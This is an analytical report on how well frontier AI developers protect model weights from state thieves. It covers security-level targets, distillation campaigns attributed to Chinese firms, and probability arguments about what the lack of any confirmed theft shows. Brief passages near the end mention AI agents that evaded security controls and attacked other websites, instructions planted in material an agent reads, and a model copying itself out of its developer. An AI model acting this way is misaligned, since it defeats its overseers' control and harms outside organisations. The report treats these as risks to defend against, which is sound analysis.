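Developers rarely publish the security level they have reached, but several have published the level they aim for. Anthropic's standard for Claude Opus 4 did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that specifically target the company. This admission is more credible than any of the document's claims about the strength of Anthropic's controls, because a company that wanted only to look safe would have left it out.

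In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google used RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Even SL4 is below the level meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as of April 2025, listed the kinds of controls that a highly capable model needs, such as limits on access and independent audits, but did not tie them to RAND's levels, which makes it harder to tell which attackers OpenAI expected to stop.

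The EU's code of practice is meant to remove that ambiguity. Companies that sign its security chapter must set a "security goal" naming the attackers their defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The code doesn't list foreign states, so a developer has some discretion over whether to include them. But a company that has told its staff and the public that states are trying to get its technology would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them.

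A security goal describes which attackers a company intends to stop, and its actual defenses may be weaker or stronger than that. Anthropic could fail to stop criminal gangs despite aiming to. It could also stop some state attackers even if its goal leaves them out, much as OpenAI's email filter stopped SweetSpecter.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, both contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse all of it. Still, Stuckey and Clinton gave time to a project based on the assumption that SL5 is years away, which suggests that neither company had already reached it.

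According to Albeu, Anthropic has now completed its public offering, the largest ever. The listing gives the company new duties to investors, including a duty to report a material breach, so its disclosures to them are another kind of statement about its security.

A company selling shares also has to describe its main risks in a prospectus. These warnings are usually weak evidence about security. A company can be sued for leaving out a risk but rarely for mentioning one, so its lawyers have good reason to mention state hackers whether or not any have broken in. Annual reports can be just as vague, as Adams and Moore found with ransomware. A specific statement about the past, such as "no one has stolen our models", would be more informative, because the company could be liable if it knew the statement was false. Even then, it would cover only thefts the company had noticed.

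### Why nobody outside can check

Christiano wrote in September 2026 that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (quoted in Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Very little of developers' security behavior or results can be verified externally. No outside body publishes a measured security level for any developer, and published audits and the few publicly known break-ins are not a substitute for one.

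A developer's secrecy about its defences doesn't necessarily mean they are weak, because publishing network plans or alarm thresholds would help thieves. RAND accepts that developers have good reasons to keep some of these details secret, but warns that when a breach could harm the public, a company's security team should not be the only judge of whether its defences are good enough.

Some checks could reveal less. 80,000 Hours describes a tool from Amodo Design, a British hardware company, that reruns a model's work on a separate machine and checks whether the model explains all the traffic leaving a group of computers. Amodo built it to help countries verify an agreement on AI. The same check could expose a thief who hides pieces of the weights in a model's answers, the method that Brown and colleagues studied. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether the answers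 its service sends out come from a particular set of weights. If outsiders could run such a check, they would not have to rely on the company's own claims about that part of its security.

An inspector with full access could also test the defences as a whole and publish only the level the company had reached. Customers and governments would learn much more than they know now, but foreign intelligence services would also learn which developer to try first. A company with poor results therefore has both a legitimate and a selfish reason to want them kept confidential. Inspectors could avoid that problem by reporting privately to a government, but the public would then have to trust the government's word instead of the company's.

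## Whether states have tried to steal advanced models

No developer has publicly confirmed losing a frontier model's weights to a spy. Outsiders can't inspect developers' defences, and the lack of confirmed thefts doesn't show that those defences work, because it may be that no capable state has seriously tried to steal the weights.

The public evidence partly supports the view that states have tried to steal advanced models. Chinese companies have copied from American models on a huge scale, but they did it by using the models much as customers do. State hackers have broken into research institutions and searched for work on AI, among other subjects. There is much less evidence of a state trying to steal the weights of a frontier model.

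### What state hackers have looked for

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) is the best evidence that states have hardly tried to steal advanced models. It reports that Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 from any of the espionage or propaganda groups it tracks. Google is well placed to notice such attacks because it builds frontier models and its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins at other companies.

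The finding covers only the groups Google tracks and the attacks it saw. It may also leave out break-ins at a developer's office systems, which aren't direct attacks on a model but could lead to one. It doesn't cover 2024, when SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, sent malicious emails to OpenAI employees. So states have probably tried at least once to breach a frontier developer, though not with much determination.

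By September 2026, Google was reporting that spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted companies' own AI models and research that spring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Google called AI assets, including model weights, "high-value targets for espionage, extortion, and resource theft", CNN reported.

In one case, extortionists stole a healthcare organisation's own AI model and its drug research, then demanded a ransom, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*. That model was probably far smaller and less closely guarded than a frontier model, but the theft shows that criminals now consider AI models worth stealing.

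Google's main example of a state attacker is a Chinese espionage group it calls UNC6508. Since at least 2023, the group has broken into medical, academic and military research organisations in North America. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* reports that the group abused an email feature to collect messages on chosen subjects, including AI, drones, naval equipment and diplomacy. Some of the intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year.

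None of the victims in these accounts is a frontier developer. UNC6508's activity is good evidence that a state-linked group wants AI research, but it doesn't show that the group wants AI more than the other subjects on its list, or that it could break into OpenAI or Google.

Some observers believe China has already succeeded. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that Chinese intelligence is very likely targeting American developers. He cites a report by the company Gladstone AI, which judged that China's spying capabilities probably already gave it access to important secrets, including weights. According to Arnold, Gladstone had unusual inside access, so its judgement is some evidence. But his article describes weaknesses that China could exploit, such as data centres' reliance on parts it controls, and doesn't identify a particular theft.

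### Copying without breaking in

A company can copy some of Claude's abilities without stealing the model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers commonly distill their own models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google object when rivals distill theirs without permission. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out in February that when companies sell access to their models, some kinds of copying no longer require a break-in.

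Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so each account could have drawn little attention. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google later reported that one campaign against its models had used more than 100 million prompts.

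In an April memo to the heads of federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and prompts designed to get around the models' restrictions, ASIS International reported.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a more detailed advisory. They named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, beginning no later than late 2024. They allegedly bought much of their access from unofficial resellers, which hid where the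 requests came from.

The agencies accused companies of this copying, and wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld noted that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. Press coverage has sometimes blurred the difference between the companies and the state. TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'* reported in April that the White House had accused China of orchestrating a campaign, but in the sentence it quoted, Kratsios accused "foreign entities, principally based in China".

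China denies the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and in September it called the American complaints about distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's progress reflected its own strength in science and technology. None of the six companies replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

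The American developers also have a commercial interest in the dispute, because sanctions would hurt competitors that sell similar models more cheaply. But several developers and three agencies have described the same methods, so large-scale distillation very likely took place. It is harder to establish how much it contributed to the Chinese models.

The distillation campaigns are also modest evidence that the Chinese companies did not have the weights of the models they were copying. A company with Claude's weights could have generated answers on its own machines, so it would have had little reason to use thousands of false accounts or to keep paying resellers until the middle of 2026. This reasoning doesn't apply to an intelligence service, which might keep a stolen model to itself to hide the theft.

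### What Congress has asked the developers

On 29 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, to ask about attempted thefts. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces their nine questions. The senators asked each company whether it believed it could "robustly secure" its model weights against Chinese attackers, how many people had privileged access to the weights, and whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft.

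The senators' evidence was limited. They cited a 2025 report on developers' vulnerabilities and the conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. A judge has since overturned the espionage part of that conviction. They also wrote that "we should expect" Chinese hackers to be highly motivated to obtain model weights, which is a reasonable prediction, but they did not describe an attempt.

Around the end of September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) requesting data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to their weights. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

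If published, the answers to Khanna's request would be the best public evidence on whether states have tried to steal advanced models, though they would cover only attempts the companies had noticed. The companies have good reason to reply privately, because attackers could learn from a detailed public list which of their operations had been discovered. Congress has also held classified briefings with leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, so some lawmakers may know much more about attempted thefts than the public does.

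### Why a state might hold back

A state gains little by stealing a model if it can download one that is nearly as good. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to use, and House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says such open models perform near the frontier. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 58 points. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro and cited 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

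A gap of about 12 points is significant, but a state may not think closing it is worth a risky operation. Distillation also helps keep the gap small. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies allege Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced commercial model at the time of the advisory. If Anthropic catches a distiller, it can close the accounts, but the distiller keeps the answers it has already collected.

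The index probably understates what a thief would gain. It covers a broad range of tasks, while an intelligence service may care mostly about a few, such as finding software flaws. It also leaves out unreleased models.

Stolen weights also lose value quickly. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax reportedly redirected its distillation to that version within 24 hours. A state that spent a year breaking into a developer might steal a model that its own companies had nearly matched by then. This weakens the case for stealing weights more than the case for stealing research secrets, some of which stay useful for years.

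A thief also needs chips to run the model, and American export controls make the best ones hard for China to buy. The shortage would matter a great deal if China wanted to offer a stolen model to its whole economy, but much less if an intelligence service used the model for its own work. A billion tokens would cost less than $5,000 by RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs. A current frontier model may cost much more to run, but a government could afford even a hundred times that amount.

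State hackers don't always need their own chips, either. Google suspects that UNC6508 installed an open model in cloud systems it had already broken into, and ran it at the victims' expense. Ticong (2026) explained in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that this also hid the hackers from the companies that monitor commercial AI services. The case also supports the argument for restraint, since an open model was apparently good enough for what the group wanted.

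Finally, a discovered theft could damage relations between the United States and China. The April memo came shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, and the September advisory shortly before he was due to receive Xi Jinping in Washington. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over distillation alone. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China had warned of "countermeasures". A confirmed theft of weights by a Chinese intelligence service would probably bring a harsher response. But diplomatic risk did not stop Storm-0558 from reading the American commerce secretary's email in 2023, so it is unlikely to be a strong deterrent on its own.

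### Why a state might try anyway

Intelligence services collect many things at once, whereas the argument for restraint depends on the theft of a model being a single expensive decision. Arnold quotes a former FBI director as saying that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, or about 730 a year. A service working on that scale can add an AI developer to its list of targets without deciding that AI matters more than everything else, just as UNC6508 added AI to the subjects it searched for in stolen email.

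Frontier models are also useful to state hackers in their own work. Google reported that UNC795, a group based in China, used its Gemini models several days a week to fix code and develop tools for break-ins. Gemini refused some of the requests, and Google disabled the accounts. If the group had stolen the weights, it could have removed the refusals and worked without Google watching. An open model offers the same privacy, so hackers would gain from a theft only if the best closed model were more capable than the best open one. That difference matters most in hacking, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that others miss.

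Distillation can replace theft only when the developer lets the public use the model, because a state has to send the model millions of questions. That rules out Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to a small group of companies, and the security model OpenAI ran on Linux, which it has not released. Distillation also doesn't reveal how a developer trained its model, so a state that wants those methods still has to recruit an insider or break in.

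Measures against distillation could make break-ins more attractive. The three agencies recommend that developers secretly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, so that a rival trains its model on poor material. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plan will frighten Chinese developers. But if the plan did work, China would lose one of its main reasons not to steal weights.

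A state may also break in long before it wants to take anything. The intruders behind BRICKSTORM kept their access for more than a year on average. An intelligence service could get into a developer's systems now, read enough to learn where the weights are, and wait for a model that is worth the risk of copying. To outsiders, this would look like restraint, even though the developer's security would already have failed.

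### Why restraint would not vouch for future models

If states have so far refrained from stealing advanced models, their reasons depended on the models and alternatives available at the time. As an invented example, suppose a model is worth 100 units to a state, and open models and distillation provide 80 of them. Stealing the weights would then add only 20 units, so a state that puts the downsides of theft at 30 would not steal them.

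Now suppose the next model is worth 200 units and the developer restricts access to it, so the alternatives still provide 80. Stealing it would add 120 units, which far exceeds the cost of the theft. That is six times the gain from stealing the last model, although the new one is worth only twice as much. The state now decides to steal the model, even if the developer's security is the same as before.

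The change could also be small or slow. If open models kept pace with closed ones, states would still gain little from theft and might continue to hold back. But a developer doesn't control how good its competitors' open models are, and it has a commercial reason to make its own models better than the free ones.

A developer also can't safely wait for the first serious attempt before strengthening its defences. It may not notice the attempt, and the buildings and chips needed for SL5 take years to prepare. An intelligence service could start preparing an operation as soon as its government decided that the next model was worth stealing.

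## What the absence of a known theft of model weights shows

By the end of November 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented case up to December 2025, and the intrusions that became public over the following year included no confirmed case.

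In the same passage, the panel warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, and it did not conclude that developers' defences work.

### What counts as a theft

The claim that no theft of model weights is known is true only under a fairly narrow definition of theft. The model must have been among the most capable of its time, and its developer must have kept the weights private. The thief must have obtained the weights themselves, and the developer, a government or a court must have confirmed the theft. Several incidents meet some but not all of these conditions.

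| Incident | Why it falls outside the definition |
|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Meta had shared the weights with approved researchers before they leaked |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee leaked a version that Mistral had shared |
| NovelAI, a small company selling AI-made stories and pictures | Its leaked image model was an adaptation of a freely available one |
| A healthcare organisation, 2026 | Extortionists took its own model, which was probably far from the frontier |
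| Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | Outsiders reportedly used the model, but no report says they copied it |
| Distillation of American models | The copiers had only the models' answers |
| Research break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | The researchers reached code or business systems, not weights |

The leaks from Meta and Mistral are the most debatable exclusions, since RAND counted one as a clear case and the other as an arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly. They show that weights can leak when a company shares them with outsiders, but they aren't evidence about break-ins. Both leaks became public because somebody posted the files online, which a spy would not do.

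News coverage sometimes makes unauthorised use sound like theft. Hart wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* that the model appeared to have fallen into the wrong hands, but access to Mythos did not give the unauthorised users a copy they could keep.

Anthropic's denial that Cathedral's researchers reached its model weights is somewhat credible because a false statement about its most valuable asset could have brought lawsuits while it was filing to list its shares. News of the break-in coincided with that filing, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). But the denial covers only that intrusion.

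### Attempts, success, detection and disclosure

A theft becomes public only after a state tries, succeeds, and is discovered, and someone then discloses the discovery. If A is the number of serious attempts, s the success rate, d the detection rate and r the disclosure rate, then:

Expected number of public cases = A × s × d × r

The chance of seeing no public case is about exp(−A·s·d·r). This is exact if A is an average and the actual number of attempts varies randomly around it, but only approximate if the number of attempts is small and fixed.

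Very different situations can lead to a low expected number of public cases. The three below use invented figures and show d and r as one number because only their product matters.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Detection × disclosure | Expected public cases | Expected actual thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States hardly try | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Defences are excellent | 20 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
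| Thefts stay hidden | 5 | 50% | 2% | 0.05 | 2.5 |

In each situation, there is a 95% chance that the public hears of no theft. But in the last one, states have stolen weights two or three times on average. Readers can't distinguish these situations from the public record alone, so any conclusion about security depends on other evidence about attempts, detection and disclosure.

### How far the silence supports strong security

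The law of likelihood, a rule from the philosophy of science, is more precise than the common saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. According to this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

The less likely a theft of model weights is to be detected and disclosed, the less anyone can learn from not hearing of one. Fossils are a standard example of the same reasoning. If two living species share an ancestor, there is some chance of finding a fossil that is intermediate between them. Failing to find one counts only slightly against a shared ancestor, because few animals become fossils and people have dug up only some of those.

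Suppose that strong security lets 5% of attempts succeed and weak security lets 60% succeed. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. With five attempts and a 10% chance that a successful theft becomes public, the chance that no theft becomes public is exp(−0.025), or about 98%, under strong security and exp(−0.3), or about 74%, under weak security. The ratio is 1.3 to 1, so someone who initially thought strong security was 50% likely should raise that to 57%.

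If half of successful thefts become public, the chance of no known theft drops to 22% under weak security, compared with 88% under strong security. That ratio of about 4 to 1 means the probability that security is strong rises to 80%. If nobody has tried to steal the weights, there would be no known theft under either hypothesis, so the probability stays at 50%.

The evidence on disclosure and detection is consistent with 2% to 60% of thefts becoming public within about three years, and the figure for thefts of model weights is probably in the upper part of that range. The number of attempts is harder to estimate. Google saw none in 2025 from the groups it tracks, but leading cyber powers run many operations, so both zero and twenty attempts are possible. The table shows how much the absence of a known theft should raise the probability that security is strong, starting from 50%, across these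 ranges.

| Serious attempts | 2% become public | 10% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 54% | 58% |
| 5 | 51% | 57% | 70% | 84% |
| 20 | 55% | 75% | 96% | Over 99% |

The high figures in the table require both many attempts and a good chance that thefts become public. Nobody can simply assume both, because the absence of known thefts makes many attempts less likely. Suppose that zero, five and twenty attempts seem equally likely at first, and that 30% of thefts would become public. Once we learn that no thefts are known, the probability of zero attempts rises from 33% to 49%, and the probability of twenty falls to 19%. The probability of strong security rises only to 65%, because a lack of attacks partly explains the absence of known thefts.

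The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial estimate. RAND and other specialists expect a top-priority state operation to defeat today's defences, so a reader might reasonably start with a 20% chance that security is strong against such operations. A ratio of 1.3 to 1 would raise that to 25%, and 4 to 1 would raise it to 50%.

The calculation so far assumes that strong and weak companies are equally good at noticing thefts, which is doubtful because a company with poor access controls often has poor logs too. Suppose a theft from the strong company has a 50% chance of becoming public, but one from the weak company has only a 10% chance. With five attempts, belief in strong security rises from 50% to 54%, not 80%. If only 2% of thefts from the weak company become public, belief in strong security falls to 48%. The absence of a known theft is then very slight evidence of weak security,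 because the few thefts from the strong company would have been more likely to become public.

The inference is even weaker for recent models. The 2% to 60% range allows about three years for a theft to become public, but Mythos was released only in April 2026. The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for over a year on average, so a group that entered a developer's network that month could easily still be there. The absence of a known theft is most informative about the models of 2023 and 2024, which states had less reason to steal.

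Reports of failed thefts could help show whether the absence of a known theft reflects strong security or a lack of attempts. If states had made twenty serious attempts and nineteen had failed, developers should have noticed some of the failures, and they like to publicise attacks they have stopped. If they noticed half of the failures and publicly described a fifth of those, about two accounts would have appeared. OpenAI has described emails that SweetSpecter sent to its staff, but did not establish that the group wanted weights. The lack of clearer accounts is modest evidence that developers have not been quietly defeating many attempts to steal their weights, though they may have reported such attempts only to the government.

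### Silence as evidence of a hidden theft

The lack of a reported theft can't be evidence that China already has the weights. A theft would have at least some chance of being reported, while no true report could exist if no theft had happened, so the lack of a report is always more probable without a theft than with one. People who believe that China has the weights may still be right that a careful thief left no trace.

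Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights exactly once. If such a theft had a 10% chance of becoming public by now, the absence of a known theft should lower that estimate to 47%. If it had a 50% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall to 33%. The reduction may be small, but the absence of a known theft can't raise the estimate.

If people take every year without a known theft as evidence that the thieves are skilful, and would take a confirmed theft as evidence that the thieves exist, then no outcome could count against their claim. The claim that security is strong can become just as impossible to disprove if its defenders treat the absence of known thefts as success and then dismiss the first confirmed theft as one company's mistake.

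Some arguments for a hidden theft do not rely on the absence of reports and should be judged on their own evidence. One example is Gladstone AI's belief that China probably had access to American weights. Finding a stolen copy on a foreign server would support that belief. An independent search of a developer's old backups and traffic records that found no theft would count against it, provided the records went back far enough. So would a large leak from an intelligence service that covered its operations against AI developers and mentioned no stolen weights.

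The absence of a known theft is much stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. If each theft has a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, a single theft has a 90% chance of staying hidden, and ten have a 35% chance of all staying hidden. If each has a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten stay hidden falls to about one in a thousand, but a single theft still has a 50% chance of staying hidden. Thefts by the same group using the same method would tend to stay hidden or come to light together, so the chance that all ten stay hidden would be somewhat higher than these figures. One theft may be enough for an attacker, since the developer can't recall the copy.

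### Whether stolen weights would show up in a rival's model

A developer might learn of a theft by finding its own model on sale elsewhere. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* describes one way to check. The developer trains its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, and later tries the passphrase on a suspect model. The training has to happen before the theft, and a thief who suspects a passphrase exists can retrain the model to try to remove the response.

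If a rival publishes its weights, the American developer can also compare them directly with its own. Many of the best Chinese models are open, and no developer has announced finding its own weights in one. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies aren't simply republishing stolen models, although heavy retraining could make a match harder to find.

Such comparisons may become less common. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. A draft Chinese rule could also restrict the overseas deployment of models that the government considers "world-leading". Outsiders could still query a closed model if the company let them use it, but they couldn't inspect its weights.

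A rival model that sounds like ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence of weight theft, because distillation has the same effect. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* describes OpenAI's accusation that people associated with Moonshot used carefully designed prompts to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. OpenAI found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, though it wasn't sure that they all belonged to one group. It also said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems. OpenAI had a strong reason to mention a break-in if it knew of one, so its statement is useful evidence that this campaign involved no theft of weights.

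The dates also show how hard it is to trace a model's abilities to their source. OpenAI says the campaign began on 1 July 2026 and intensified later that month, with a surge of up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it can't have trained that version on answers from the surge, although it may have used earlier ones.

Another possible sign of theft is a sudden jump in the quality of a company's models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. A company that started selling a stolen frontier model would close that gap immediately. The gap is therefore evidence against open commercial use of recent stolen weights, but weaker evidence against use of older ones, which might perform much like the models Chinese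 companies already have.

The gap may also close without any theft. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as good as Mythos within months. When that happens, some people will suspect theft, but the model's test scores alone won't show whether its developer stole weights, trained it on another model's answers or did good research.

A state would have good reasons to keep a stolen model secret. Banerjee argues that it would struggle to make money by selling access, because the original developer has more chips and could serve customers more cheaply. Publishing the weights would also reveal the theft and damage the state's diplomatic relations. The thief could gain more by removing the safety training and using the model for surveillance or weapons development. Banerjee says he wrote the post hastily, but these incentives don't depend on any disputed technical claim.

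Private use of stolen weights is hard to observe from outside. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could discover people using Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. Anthropic could not see how an intelligence service used stolen weights on the service's own machines.

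The theft of a model could eventually become visible if the model sped up a rival's research. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that stole it might improve its own models unusually quickly. But outsiders would see only the faster progress, which could have many explanations. The theft of a model that gave little help with research might leave no public trace, since weights reveal a model's architecture but not much about how its developer trained it.

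### From technology firms to AI developers

There is far more evidence about break-ins at technology firms than about attempts to steal model weights. Some of these firms are also AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the intrusion into Microsoft's email as a breach at a leading AI company, and Google also develops frontier models. But the firms' record is an imperfect guide to weight theft, because stealing email or source code involves fewer obstacles than stealing weights.

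To steal weights over a network, a thief has to get into the company, reach a machine that holds the weights, and get the file out. Suppose he has a 90% chance of getting in. If he then has an 80% chance at each of the other two stages, his overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. If he instead has a 30% chance of reaching the weights and a 20% chance of getting them out, his overall chance is about 5%.

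These results are close to the weak and strong success rates in the earlier example, although getting in is equally easy in both cases. The breaches at Microsoft and F5 mostly show that states can complete the first stage and then take something small. They barely test the other two stages, so they can't show which success rate is more accurate.

At the first stage, many AI developers are at some disadvantage because they are young companies that had to build their security while growing very fast. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Anthropic's security team went from two part-time people to a few dozen, with plans to double again soon. The team has grown since, but Google had been rebuilding its login systems for more than a decade before Anthropic existed. On the other hand, a new company has fewer forgotten accounts and old login systems, and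 usually fewer products to defend than Microsoft, though the research break-ins of 2026 showed how much developers rely on other companies' software.

AI developers also depend on specialised software that attackers may find easier to exploit. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the director of the RAND centre that studied the protection of weights. Nevo called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and said it was less secure than other software infrastructure. He said that nobody usually audits the software built into AI chips, and that the documentation of some important tools warns against using them where security matters. The interview is more than two years old, and developers may have fixed or replaced some of these tools. If the weakness persists, it helps a thief most at the second stage, because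 the machines that hold the weights run this software.

Developers can also gain an advantage over ordinary software firms at the second stage, because fewer employees need access to weights than to source code. That advantage shrinks each time a developer copies the weights to another data centre or gives another research team direct access.

AI agents complicate this stage. Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic and OpenAI reported incidents over the summer of 2026 in which their models evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. A company with such agents has to guard against software that can look for ways around its restrictions. A state might exploit an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, which could be easier than bribing an engineer. Banerjee also lists the possibility that a model copies itself out of the company with no outside thief involved.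 But developers can also use agents to watch for intruders, so it isn't clear whether agents raise or lower the success rate overall.

Model weights are large files, which makes them harder to get out of a company if it limits outgoing data and guards its drives. Attackers therefore probably succeed less often at stealing weights than at stealing source code from the same company. There is little reason to expect AI developers to protect research secrets better than technology firms do, and their habit of sharing ideas widely is a reason to expect them to do worse.

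Security also differs among AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some had publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. A company without such a commitment may still have good defences, but outsiders have less reason to assume that it does.

An average success rate can hide differences between developers. Suppose that four developers each stop 95% of attempts and a fifth stops only 40%. An attacker who chose among them at random would succeed 16% of the time, but a state that identified the weakest would succeed 60% of the time. If the five models were about equally good, that state would have little reason to attack the other four developers.
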